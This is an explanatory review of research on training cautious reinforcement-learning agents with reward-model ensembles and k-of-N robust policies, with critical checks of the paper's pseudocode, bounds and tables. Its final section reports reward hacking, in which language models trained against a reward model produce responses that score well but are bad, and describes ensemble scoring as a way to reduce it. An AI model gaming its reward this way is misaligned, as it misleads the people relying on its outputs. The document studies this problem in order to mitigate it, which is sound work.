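# Learning to be cautious: using reward ensembles to act safely in novel situations

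## The problem: acting where no reward was ever given

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Training covers only some of the situations the agent will later meet. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2025), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and three colleagues ask what the agent should do in the rest. They posted a first version as a preprint in October 2021 and published the revised text in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in October 2025.

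The motivating example uses MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The agent sees one image and picks one of eleven actions. Ten actions each name a digit, with a reward of +1 if the name is right and 0 if it is wrong. The eleventh gives a reward of +0.25 for any image. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees a boot from a similar collection of clothing images and must choose an action.

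Most people would take the eleventh action, which has always given a reward of +0.25, while each of the others has usually given none. A guess among the other ten is better on average only if it has more than a one-in-four chance of being right, and someone with no idea which of the ten names applies has a one-in-ten chance.

### Why a single reward model guesses

A reward model is a neural network that learns to predict the reward of each action in a given situation. The simplest agent trains one such network on the digits and takes the action with the highest predicted reward for any new image. The paper uses this agent, which extrapolates from familiar images to new ones, as its baseline. Mohammedalamen and colleagues found that it takes the eleventh action less than 2% of the time on clothing images.

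Picking the action with the highest predicted reward causes the problem, because a single digit prediction above 0.25 is enough to beat the eleventh action. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the ten digit predictions independently had a one-in-three chance of being above 0.25 on an image of a boot. All ten would then be below it with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. Real predictions are not independent, but exactly one digit name earned a reward of +1 on every training image, which probably makes the network more likely to predict a high reward for one name on a boot too.

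A network may not have to behave this way. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur et al., 2023) found across eight datasets that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is roughly the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. The paper suggests that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so terms that don't depend on the input come to dominate the output. For a reward model that minimises squared error, the constant is each action's average reward in training. In one test, an agent earned +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward was −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, and an agent with a single reward model did abstain more often as the images got noisier.

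By the same reasoning, the agent should act correctly when shown the boot. Its average rewards are about 0.1 for each digit and 0.25 for the eleventh action, so a network whose predictions drifted all the way to those averages would correctly choose the eleventh action. Evidently the networks in the boot experiment don't drift that far. The stakes may explain part of the difference. With a penalty of −4, a guess is worth making only if it has a better than 80% chance of being right, so even a partial loss of confidence leads the agent to abstain. In the boot experiment, the predicted reward for a digit only has to stay above 0.25 for the agent to guess. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions, including adversarial inputs (images altered on purpose to fool a network), and can't yet say when to rely on the drift, so a designer can't count on it to make an agent cautious.

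A later experiment in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) is a plainer example of the failure. A simulated robot learned to water plants in a room where it could observe rewards in only one half. The other half also held cacti, and watering a cactus earned a reward of −1 that the robot never saw. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralization and measure it as the reward model's squared error where rewards are hidden, divided by its error where they are visible. The ratio was 1.004 when both halves held only ordinary plants and over two billion with the cacti. Rewards in that room run from −1 to +1, so a sensible prediction can't have a squared error much above 4. The second ratio must therefore be so large mainly because the error was near zero in the half the robot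 learned from.

### Familiar and novel decision problems

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving to each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which sets how much later rewards count. A policy π assigns to each state a probability for each action. To score a policy one also needs a reward function r, which gives a number for each step. The policy's value is then

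v(π; r) = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rᵢ is the reward at step i and E stands for the average over everything random in the policy and the environment. The factor (1 − γ) keeps the value on the same scale as a single reward. With γ = 0 only the first reward counts, and the problem becomes what researchers call a contextual bandit: see something, act once, collect. The digit task is of this kind.

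Mohammedalamen and colleagues split the agent's world into two MDPs. The agent receives rewards in the familiar MDP, here the digits, but not in the novel MDP, here the clothing. The researchers deliberately define no reward function for the novel MDP, so nobody can score the agent's behavior there. Instead, they look at what the agent does and judge whether it resembles caution. This evaluation is subjective, but a reward function for the clothing would have decided in advance what they wanted to study. They also assume that the agent knows how its actions change the state and is unsure only about rewards.

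The agent trains, then acts without further reward or learning. *Learning to be cautious* studies this setup rather than continual learning on the grounds that most current AI systems work this way. It focuses on the agent's first response to something new. Its real-world example is a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time. Snow makes the road more dangerous and changes how it looks, so the car's predictions are likely to get worse just as mistakes become more serious.

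### What the agent is unsure about

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. Someone about to roll a fair die doesn't know which number will come up, and studying the die won't help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If the die may be loaded, the person is also unsure of the probabilities, but could learn them by rolling it many times.

Many risk-averse methods in reinforcement learning are based on the spread of outcomes that chance can produce for each action, and they favor actions whose bad outcomes are mild. These methods make no difference on the digit task, because a given image and action always produce the same reward, so the worst outcome is the same as the average one. An agent built on them behaves like the extrapolating agent. Where rewards do vary by chance, Mohammedalamen and colleagues see a different fault, which is that the agent avoids every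 gamble, including those it knows well.

Gathering information doesn't solve the problem either. In a classic puzzle, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and a careful agent listens before opening one. An agent looking at the boot can't learn more this way, because it already sees the whole image and will receive no reward.

The 2025 article defines caution as "risk aversion in the face of epistemic uncertainty", where epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains after repeated interaction with the environment. The definition is meant to cover ordinary human habits, such as seeking oversight when it is available or preferring situations where mistakes have milder consequences.

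The first version of the paper, from 2021, was more guarded. A footnote warned against equating cautious behaviour with robustness to epistemic uncertainty, because the outcome depends critically on what the agent is uncertain about. That warning still seems right. An agent that is wrongly sure that boots are sevens has no uncertainty to be averse to, so it can satisfy the later definition while still guessing. Cautious behaviour therefore depends heavily on whether the agent's uncertainty rises when it should.

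### Constraints and safe actions chosen in advance

Designers usually specify the safety requirements themselves. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises reward only among policies that stay within certain limits, such as a ban on entering particular states. Mohammedalamen and colleagues object that a designer must then know in advance which states or actions are safe, and no designer can list every hazard in a realistic application. They grant that an expert can produce a cautious policy this way, but argue that the agent has not learned to be cautious.

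The objection is slightly too broad, because some algorithms start without full knowledge of the constraints and learn them from experience (Liaw and Plaut, 2025, *Learning When Not to Learn*). Those algorithms generally assume that a single violation does limited harm and that the agent has a fallback policy that meets the constraints by a known margin. They also need feedback while running, which the boot setting rules out.

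A simpler idea is to tell the agent that action eleven is safe, and have it take that action whenever an image doesn't look like a digit. Mohammedalamen and colleagues concede that this would be easy and effective here. Their complaint is that safety differs from task to task, and that the burden on the designer grows as tasks get more complicated. (Stopping is a decent default for a robot arm and a poor one for a car on a motorway.)

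Still, having a known safe action makes it possible to prove something about real rewards. In the model that Liaw and Plaut study, the agent sees an input, a point in n-dimensional space, on each of T rounds. It can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a policy that it already has, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. They assume that the policy does well at the origin, which stands for the training data, and that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. An input's distance from the training data therefore limits how bad a mistake can be.

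The algorithm always abstains beyond a radius of about ln T from the origin. Within that radius, it divides the space into small cubes and tracks the average reward it has received in each. It keeps committing in a cube while a positive reward remains plausible, and permanently stops once the average plus a margin for error falls below zero.

Liaw and Plaut measure success by regret, the total reward lost compared with making the better choice on every round. They prove that when inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average loss per round shrinks to zero. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound is T^((n+1)/(n+2)), plus T times the chance that an input falls outside the radius.

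Some caution is also provably unavoidable. If the inputs have infinite expected distance from the origin, there is a reward function under which any algorithm that always commits on the first round has infinite expected regret. But caution is not always enough. If all the inputs lie at distance T, committing might give a reward of 1 every time or lose about LT in a single round, and the agent can't tell which without trying. No algorithm gets sublinear regret in this case, because an agent that never commits may forgo a total reward of T, while one that commits even once may lose about LT.

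A learned approach offers no comparable guarantee. The guarantees in *Learning to Be Cautious* concern how well a policy does under the agent's own learned beliefs about reward, so they don't help with boots if those beliefs are wrong about boots. Liaw and Plaut bound losses in the rewards that the agent actually gets. Their bound requires the safe action, a meaningful distance, known values for L and the noise, and an agent that keeps receiving rewards when it commits. It also weakens quickly in high dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which would make the exponent 785/786, so the bound is almost useless for raw images.

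An agent still needs some assumption to learn caution. Liaw and Plaut describe a "Heaven or Hell problem" with two actions, one of unbounded benefit and one of unbounded harm, where an agent has no clue which is which and can only guess. An agent that learns caution without safety information from its designer must therefore rely on something else. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' agent relies on the way neural networks happen to generalise from familiar rewards.

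### Detecting the unfamiliar

One could also build a detector for inputs that the agent doesn't understand. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines this idea precisely. For each input, the learner either predicts the output to within a set accuracy ε or answers "I don't know". The chance that it ever makes an inaccurate prediction must stay below δ, and it can answer "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

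One of their algorithms keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and makes a prediction only when all of them agree. For example, suppose a bar has n regular customers. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner must predict whether there will be a fight each night without being told who these two are. There are n(n − 1) possible pairs. Each time the learner says "I don't know", it sees whether a fight happened, which rules out at least one pair, so it abstains at most n(n − 1) − 1 times.

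The learner eventually stops saying "I don't know" because it gets the true answer each time it does, but it never gets an answer for the boot. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) point out in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* that the standard framework is also limited to learners that can represent the real environment without error, which is a demanding requirement for a network trained on digits.

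Mohammedalamen and colleagues have a different objection. Such a learner separates the known from the unknown, but someone still has to decide what the agent does about the unknown, for instance by adding a rule to take action eleven. The same detector can be used in a reckless agent as well as a careful one, as the framework's origins show. Li and colleagues drew it from exploration algorithms such as Rmax, which encourage an agent to seek out unknown states to learn about them.

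*Learning to Be Cautious* also uses disagreement between hypotheses. Mohammedalamen and colleagues train many reward models on the same digits. Then, with no rule for unfamiliar images, they look for a policy that does well even under the models that rate it worst, a criterion called k-of-N robustness.

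## Building the agent: the reward ensemble and the robust policy

After training the reward models, Mohammedalamen and colleagues search for a policy over T rounds. In each round the algorithm:

1. draws N reward models that it has not yet used;
2. works out the value of the current policy under each of them;
3. averages the k models that give the lowest values into a single reward function;
4. shifts the policy towards the actions that would have done better under that function.

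In the experiments T is 100 and N is 10 or 20.

### Training the ensemble

The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Many networks fit the digits about equally well, but the training data don't determine what they should predict for a boot, so their predictions tend to vary more for boots than for digits. Mohammedalamen and colleagues use this variation as a stand-in for a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions given the data, which is intractable to compute for images. The stand-in is fairly loose, since its prior results from the architecture, starting weights and training procedure rather than from a deliberate choice.

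A search with N = 20 and T = 100 uses 2,000 networks, and training them takes nearly all of the computing time. Each image experiment took about 50 GPU hours, or 90 seconds per network. The driving task, in which a simulated car moves along a two-lane road, took about 835 CPU hours. Training each of its networks took 25 minutes, while a full search of 100 rounds took only three. Training a smaller ensemble and drawing from it repeatedly would take less computation, but the policy would then be robust only with respect to that smaller set.

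The researchers ran each image search ten times and each driving search five times. Between runs they reshuffled the same 2,000 networks, so the spread of the results does not include variation from training a new ensemble.

### Why the models agree about a constant reward

The agent can prefer the eleventh action, which acts as a request for help, only if the networks still predict a reward of about 0.25 for it when the image is a boot. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain in the 2021 version why they might. The last layer of a network computes each predicted reward as a weighted sum of image features plus a constant, the bias. The reward for asking for help is always 0.25, so a network can predict it perfectly with every weight at zero and the bias at 0.25, which gives the same prediction for any image. They argue that training should reach this solution if it favors small weights at all.

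But the training of the image networks included no explicit preference of this kind. The usual way to add one is weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training. The researchers set it to 0 for the image networks and to 0.00001 for the driving networks.

Fitting the data may be enough by itself to make the ensemble agree about help. The last layer of an image network receives only 15 features. If these vary independently across the 60,000 digits, any nonzero weight makes the prediction for help vary too, which adds error, so training should push the weights to zero. But if a feature is zero on every digit and active on clothing, no training example would correct its weight. Agreement is therefore likely, though not assured.

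The rewards for the ten digit names, however, do depend on the image, so their weights can't go to zero. The prediction for a boot therefore depends on which features each network happened to learn.

### Scoring a policy by its worst models

The k-of-N criterion comes from Chen and Bowling, in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (2012), who describe it as a game. Chance draws N possible MDPs. An adversary picks the k of them in which the agent's policy does worst, and chance then selects one of those k. The agent sees none of this and has to act with a single policy. A policy that does as well as possible against this adversary is k-of-N robust. (Mohammedalamen and colleagues average the k worst models instead of selecting one, which gives the same expected value with less noise.)

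With k = N, the adversary has no choice to make, and the criterion is the policy's average value. With k = 1 and a large N, the criterion is close to the policy's worst-case value. The designer picks both numbers to set how pessimistic the agent should be for a given task, so the agent does not learn how cautious to be. The numbers contain no information about which actions are safe.

The criterion is a smoothed version of conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. At the 5% level, a policy's CVaR is its average value under the 5% of reward models that give it the lowest values. As N grows with k/N fixed, the k-of-N criterion approaches CVaR at the level k/N.

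When N is small, k-of-N only roughly matches CVaR. The worst of 20 random draws falls outside the worst 5% of models with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so 1-of-20 is a good deal milder than CVaR at 5%. Chen and Bowling found that such differences affect behaviour when they compared policies for 1-of-5 and 10-of-50, which have the same ratio, in a simulated diabetes task. The 10-of-50 policy did slightly better in the worst fifth of cases but worse in the good ones. That makes sense, because 1-of-5 puts about a third of its weight outside the worst fifth and 10-of-50 only about a ninth.

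Chen and Bowling prove that the k-of-N criterion has an efficient approximation, and extend the result to a broad class of criteria that never give a better case more weight than a worse one. Optimising a single percentile instead, such as the value that a policy reaches in 90% of cases, is NP-hard in general, so it probably has no efficient solution.

### An example with four models

Suppose four reward models make the following predictions for one new image, and the algorithm draws the same four models in every round. The agent can guess A, guess B or ask for help.

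| Model | Guess A | Guess B | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The best policy depends on k:

| k | Best policy | Average value under the k worst models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | always A | 0.425 |
| 3 | 47% A, 53% B | 0.302 |
| 2 | always help | 0.25 |
| 1 | always help | 0.25 |

With k = 4, A is the best choice because it has the highest plain average. With k = 3, A alone has a value of only 0.267, because the adversary leaves out model 1, the one most favourable to A. Mixing in B helps because models 1 and 2 then give the policy the same value, about 0.47, so leaving out either one lowers the agent's value by the same amount. With k = 2, the best mix of guesses has a value of 0.243, slightly less than the reward for help. With k = 1, its value is 0.156.

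The ranking applies to the policy as a whole. Averaging the three lowest predictions for each action separately would give 0.267 for A and 0.1 for B, and the agent would always choose A. It would miss the benefit of hedging. (Hedging of this kind is less comforting in a one-off decision, since the agent still has to name a single digit in the end.)

The ranking also depends on how many new images the policy covers. The algorithm can optimise one policy for a whole set of images (the all-images regime), ranking each model by the policy's average value across that set. A model that predicts very low rewards for one particular boot may then never be among the k worst. The algorithm can also optimise a separate policy for each image (the single-image regime). The adversary can then pick the models that are worst for that image, which strengthens the effect of a small k.

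### Updating the policy

The algorithm finds these policies by regret matching, a learning rule the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000. In each round, an action's regret is the reward it would have earned minus the reward the current policy earned, both averaged over the k worst models. The algorithm adds up each action's regret across rounds and plays the actions in proportion to their totals, leaving out any with a negative total.

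In an example with the four models above and k = 1, the policy starts by choosing each of the three actions a third of the time. Its values under the models are 0.417, 0.383, 0.317 and 0.15, so model 4 is the worst. Under model 4, the rewards are 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.25 for help. Subtracting the policy's value of 0.15 gives regrets of −0.15, 0.05 and 0.10. The next policy therefore chooses B a third of the time and help two thirds of the time.

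That policy does worst under model 3, where A's reward is 0.7, and the next update shifts the policy to about 68% A and 32% help. Early rounds can change the policy this much, but each round changes it less as the total for help grows, and the search converges on help.

For tasks with many steps, the algorithm uses counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a method for solving games with hidden information. CFR runs a separate copy of regret matching at every decision point, which here means every state. Because actions affect later rewards, the regret of an action in a state is the value of taking it and then following the current policy, minus the value of following the current policy from that state. In the driving task, the algorithm computes these values under all N models in every round because it needs them to find the k worst models.

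### A discrepancy in the pseudocode

The text and proofs of the 2025 article refer to standard regret matching, but the printed pseudocode replaces each negative regret with zero before adding it to the total, so a total can never fall. Standard regret matching adds negative regrets too, and leaves an action out only while its total is below zero. A well-studied variant, regret matching⁺, resets the total itself to zero whenever it would become negative. Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023) use that variant for a different k-of-N problem in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, and it does come with a guarantee.

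The two rules give different policies by the second round of the example. B's regret in that round is −0.167. Under standard regret matching, B's total regret falls from 0.05 to −0.117, so B drops out of the policy. Under the printed rule, the total stays at 0.05 and B keeps a probability of about 7%.

This can lead to a wrong answer that more rounds won't fix. Suppose one reward model in ten predicts 1 for a guess, the other nine predict 0, and all predict 0.25 for help. Let N = k = 1, so the aim is to maximise average value. The guess is worth 0.1 on average, so standard regret matching converges on help. Under the printed rule, the rare favourable draws raise the guess's total and the unfavourable ones never lower it. The policy settles at guessing about 37% of the time, with an average value of 0.195 instead of 0.25. The rule can also leave some weight on help when guessing is better.

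It may just be an error in the paper's description of the algorithm. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' code is public, and checking it would show which rule produced the results.

### The guarantee for problems without a fixed end

Chen and Bowling proved their guarantee for tasks that stop after a set number of steps. Driving has no natural end, so Mohammedalamen and colleagues extend the theory to continuing MDPs. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the best of the T policies that the search produces has a k-of-N value within ε of the highest possible, where

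ε = C / ((1 − γ)T) + 4U√(2 log(1/p) / T), with C = 2U√(|A|T).

U is a bound on the size of any reward, and |A| is the number of actions. The first term accounts for the regret that remains after T rounds of learning, and the second accounts for the possibility of an unlucky draw of models.

The proof relies on a known lemma about MDPs. The difference in value between two policies equals the average advantage of the better policy's actions over the other policy, across the states the better policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. Regret matching keeps the total regret of every action in every state at or below C, which grows only with the square root of T, so no competing policy can be far ahead on average once T is large.

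The bound is informative only if T is very large. For driving, γ is 0.99, there are five actions and T is 100, which makes the first term about 45U. All values lie between −U and U, so two policies can never differ by more than 2U, and the bound adds no information. Reducing the first term to 0.1U would take about 20 million rounds. Each round trains 20 new networks at 25 minutes each, so training would take about 19,000 years on the processor that the researchers used.

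The bound is tighter for the image tasks, because γ = 0 removes the division by a small number. With eleven actions, 100 rounds and p = 0.05, the two terms still add up to about 1.6U. In the digit task U is 1 and rewards run from 0 to 1, so a bound of about 1.6 is uninformative too.

Worst-case bounds are often very loose, and the search may well do far better than this one guarantees. The theorem shows that the method eventually converges, but it offers no real support for the particular policies in the experiments, which have to be judged by their measured behaviour.

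The experiments also depart from the theorem by using the last policy of each search. The theorem covers the best policy in the sequence or, with a weaker bound, one picked at random. Chen and Bowling's guarantee likewise requires stopping at a random round, but in practice they stop when it is convenient, which they consider random enough.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues report that the policies' values level off fairly early and vary little between runs, and conclude that more rounds would not change much. This seems like decent evidence that the last policy is typical of the later ones. It is weaker evidence that those policies are close to optimal, because a search can also level off below the best possible value, as the printed update rule does at 0.195.

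### What the algorithm needs to know

Mohammedalamen and colleagues name three main limits. The algorithm stores its regrets in a table with an entry for every state, it evaluates each policy exactly, and it assumes the transitions are known. A table works for a small grid where the driver sees two squares ahead, but not for the camera images of a real car. They suggest replacing the table with a learned function and the exact values with estimates, as other researchers have done with CFR in games. The theorem would not automatically apply to that version.

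Known transitions are a strong requirement because the algorithm searches for a policy in the novel MDP. The reward models need only familiar data, but to compute a policy the algorithm needs the new states and the effects of each action in them. This is trivial when the task is a single image, but for a car driving on snow for the first time, the algorithm would already need an accurate model of how the car handles on snow.

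Relaxing the assumption makes the problem much harder. If only the rewards are uncertain and the agent never observes them, it cannot learn about them from its past, so its policy can depend on the current state alone. If the transitions are uncertain too, the policy may need to depend on the whole history of states and actions, because an earlier skid, for example, is evidence about how slippery the road is. In Chen and Bowling's diabetes task, which has nine states, three actions and three steps, this raises the number of decision points from 27 to 6,813. The number grows exponentially with the number of steps, which is unlimited in a task like driving.

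## Testing whether the agent is cautious

Clothing images have no reward to score the agent by, so Mohammedalamen and colleagues compare policies that differ in how pessimistic they are. The image tests use 1-of-20, 1-of-10, 5-of-10 and 10-of-10 policies, along with the extrapolating baseline. The 10-of-10 policy is a useful control because it averages over the same ensemble without pessimism. If 1-of-20 behaves differently, the difference can't come from averaging many networks.

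### Asking for help

The simplest test is the digit task, which uses 10,000 clothing images and 20,800 handwritten letters as the novel images. In the all-images regime, the 1-of-20 agent asks for help on 29% of the clothing and up to 6% of the letters. In the single-image regime, it asks for help on 89% of the clothing, 46 times as often as the baseline, and on 68% of the letters, 69 times as often.

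An agent that always asked for help would also pass this test, so performance on digits matters too. Even in the single-image regime, 1-of-20 names 96.9% of the test digits correctly.

The 89% figure applies to an agent that can work out a new policy for each strange image. Using one policy for all the clothing images gives much less caution, since even the most cautious policy then names a digit for about seven images in ten.

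The results for letters show that the agent is cautious about images that look strange to it, but not about unfamiliar ones that look familiar. In the single-image regime, 1-of-20 almost never asks for help with an O, and asks on only about 10% of S's, 20% of I's and 30% of L's and Z's. It usually names the digit that the letter resembles. The main text also lists J as digit-like, although the agent asks for help on about 90% of J's. One passage in the journal appendix says that the agent asks for help more often on digit-like letters, but the main text and the figure both show that it asks less often.

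### No help action

The agent might simply have learned to like an action whose reward never varies. To rule this out, Mohammedalamen and colleagues remove the help action and change the rewards. Naming digit *a* now earns a + 1 if it is right and −(a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. If all ten digits are equally common, always giving the same name earns on average

(1/10)(a + 1) − (9/10)(a + 2)/9 = −0.1

whatever the name. The stakes differ, though. A wrong 0 costs 0.22 and a wrong 9 costs 1.22, so low digits are the cautious choice. A detector for unfamiliar images would not be enough here, because the designer has no safe action to attach to it.

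On clothing, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 policies choose lower digits on average than the policies without pessimism. On letters, the differences are smaller in the all-images regime, but the policies rank in the same order.

This is better evidence than the help test that the agent can find a cautious action for itself, but the mechanism may be fairly simple. The researchers weighted the training error for each digit by 1/(a + 1)², which penalises errors less where rewards are larger. The networks therefore probably disagree more about the reward for a 9 than for a 0, which would lead a pessimistic agent to favour low digits.

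### Help that is only sometimes available

In both of those tests, an agent could act cautiously without looking at its input, by always asking for help or always saying 0. The next test brings back the help action and adds an on/off signal to the image. When the signal is on, help earns +1/20, more than any wrong answer and less than any right one. When the signal is off, help earns −11/9, as bad as wrongly naming a 9.

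When the signal is on, the robust policies ask for help on clothing and letters much more often than the policies without pessimism. When it is off, they never ask and choose low digits instead, so a fixed preference for one action can't explain their behavior.

However, the agent had seen the signal in both positions during training, so only the image was new. The test shows that the agent can use a cue it already understands to be cautious about an unfamiliar image, but not what it would do with an unfamiliar cue.

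### Less training data

If the caution is learned, it should depend on the training data. Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the original help test with 1%, 10% and 100% of the digits. They also added random noise to the rewards, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network would need more than one example to learn that help gives the same reward for every image.

With 1% of the training images, increasing robustness did not make the agent cautious. "Learning to be cautious" attributes this to the networks not having seen enough data to infer that asking for help gives a small but constant reward. The training schedule fits this explanation, since each network saw the same 600 images 10,000 times. That is probably enough to memorise much of the noise and so predict different rewards for help on different images.

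"No caution" may be slightly too strong, because in the single-image regime 1-of-20 asked for help on about 30% of A's at the 1% level, compared with 10% for the baseline. But the effect was much weaker than with more data, when 1-of-20 asked for help on about 90% of A's at the 10% level and 80% at the 100% level.

One stated goal was to show that caution increases with training. Caution did increase when the training data grew from 1% to 10% of the dataset, but the link between robustness and caution was weaker again with the full dataset. Perhaps networks that have seen more digits also agree more about images that aren't digits. If so, collecting more familiar data could make an agent less cautious.

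### Driving

Unlike the earlier tests, which involve a single choice, the driving test requires the agent to plan. Its car moves at a speed from 0 to 3 along a two-lane road with a ditch on each side. The agent can see two squares ahead, so at full speed it enters a square it couldn't see when it chose its action. The reward is +1 for each square forward, −2 for each ditch square, and −2 times the car's speed for hitting an obstacle.

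Obstacles appear only in the ditches during training, but in the novel version they also appear on the road. The policies without pessimism almost always drive at full speed, as they do on the familiar road. The more robust policies drive more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that some of the reward models extend the penalty for a collision from the ditch to the road, and that pessimism gives those models more influence.

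This is probably the most persuasive of the five tests, because nobody told the agent that braking was safe and the cautious behaviour takes several steps. But the researchers describe the robust policies' driving only on the novel road. Without the policies' speeds on the familiar road, it is hard to tell how much of the slowing is a response to the obstacles.

### The cost on familiar digits

Caution also makes the agent worse at the task it learned. The table shows the results on 10,000 test digits in the single-image regime, where the robust policies are most cautious.

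| Policy | Help always available: correct | Asks for help | Help signalled, signal on: correct | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-20 | 96.9% | 2.8% | 84.1% | 10.4% |
| 1-of-10 | 98.0% | 1.7% | 90.7% | 3.3% |
| 5-of-10 | 99.1% | 0.4% | 98.8% | 0.1% |
| 10-of-10 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 0.1% |

In the original help test, caution reduces the reward on digits only slightly. The 1-of-20 policy averages about 0.976 per digit, against 0.994 for 10-of-10. Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how often new things turn up. If giving a piece of clothing any digit name earned 0, the 1-of-20 policy would earn more than an agent that was as accurate as 10-of-10 but never asked for help on clothing, provided at least about 7.5% of the images were clothing. With a serious penalty for wrong names, the threshold would be much lower.

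Accuracy falls much more when a signal controls help. It drops by 15 percentage points, and requests for help account for only about two thirds of that. The 1-of-20 policy also misnames 5.5% of the digits, compared with 0.7% for 10-of-10, perhaps because it sometimes names a low digit to limit its losses. Its accuracy is 88.5% with the signal off. In the all-images regime, it keeps 97.5% accuracy with the signal on.

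The main text of the article understates how often the agent asks for help on familiar digits. It gives a rate below 2% even for the most robust policies, but the appendix reports 2.83% for 1-of-20.

The baseline figures for the signal test also look wrong. They are 89.43% correct with the signal on and 94.96% with it off, which match, including the margins of error, the figures for the baseline networks trained on 1% and 10% of the digits in the data test. The columns were already identical in Mohammedalamen and colleagues' 2021 version, so this is probably an old copying error. The 10-of-10 policy is the safer comparison. None of these errors affects the results on clothing.

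### Who decides how cautious the agent is?

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also tried different rewards for asking for help. At 0.1, which is what a blind guess earns on average, the robust policies ask for help on new images less often than at 0.25. At 0.5, they ask almost every time.

The reward for help changes behaviour on familiar digits too. As it rises from 0.1 to 0.25 to 0.5, the accuracy of 1-of-20 in the single-image regime falls from 98.8% to 96.9% to 92.4%. (The appendix text describes accuracy as improving, contrary to its own tables.)

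The designer also picks k and N, so one could object that all three numbers are the task-specific safety settings the method was meant to avoid. The researchers answer that practitioners should choose k and N because some applications need more caution than others. They also stress that the policies rank in the same order at all three rewards.

That answer seems right about which action is cautious, since the same 1-of-20 setting leads the agent to ask for help in one task and name low digits in another, with no change to the algorithm. It is less convincing about the amount of caution, because a designer would have to set it without any rewards from the novel situation. The designer can measure how much worse a setting makes the agent perform on familiar digits, but not whether it makes the agent cautious enough when it sees boots.

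### Harm that no model predicts

The method can respond only to harm that at least one reward model predicts. If 5% of the models predict harm from an action, a draw of 20 models has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, while a draw of 10 has a 40% chance.

This makes a big difference to what the agent will risk. Suppose that all the other models predict a reward of 1 for the action, and that help gives a reward of 0.25. The 1-of-20 policy prefers help if the harm is worse than about −0.17, while the 1-of-10 policy prefers it only if the harm is worse than about −0.87.

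If none of the models predicts the harm, no choice of k and N helps. The driving agent could slow down because the networks had already learned that collisions are bad, and some of them generalized this to the road. If training had included no obstacles, the networks would have had no collision penalty to generalize, and the robust policies would have had little incentive to brake.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling's plant-watering robot illustrates this danger. It watered cacti because it never saw the penalty for doing so. Their paper (preprint May 2025, journal article 2026) studies monitored MDPs, in which the agent sees its reward only some of the time. Generalising to hidden rewards is sometimes correct. When the unmonitored half of the room held only ordinary plants, the robot was right to water them, although in theory no agent could know that it should. An agent that refused to act without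 visible rewards would have let them dry out.

"Learning to be cautious" tests caution by training 500 reward models in a new room where the agent could see the penalty for watering cacti. The unmonitored half also held five new kinds of plant. An agent with a single reward model watered one of these about 4.0 times per episode, roughly as often as ordinary plants, and rarely watered the other four. The features that encode this plant are the exact opposite of those for a cactus, which may have made it look like a "super-plant". The 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 policies watered it about a fifth as often as the single-model agent did, and watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more.

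This is encouraging but fairly thin evidence. The headline reduction comes mostly from one kind of plant, and the 95% confidence interval for the single model's 4.0 runs from 0.81 to 8.02. There is no 10-of-10 control, and 1-of-10 waters the plant almost as much as 5-of-10, so simple averaging may explain much of the improvement. Mohammedalamen and Bowling also report no robust policy for the earlier room with the hidden penalty, which would have been the harder test.

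### Evidence from language models

Language models offer a larger test of reward ensembles, in which results can be checked against known answers. Developers often train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. With enough of this training, the language model produces responses that score well but are bad, a problem known as reward hacking or overoptimization.

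Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, so they could measure the true score. They trained five smaller reward models on its preferences and scored each response by the lowest of the five. In principle this works as long as at least one model does not overestimate the response. (The k-of-N criterion differs in ranking models by the value of the whole policy, not of each response.)

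Coste and colleagues first tried best-of-n selection, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, worst-case scoring showed no overoptimization, even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Averaging the five scores did lead to overoptimization when those labels were wrong. When they trained the language model on the scores, worst-case scoring reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably hurt performance.

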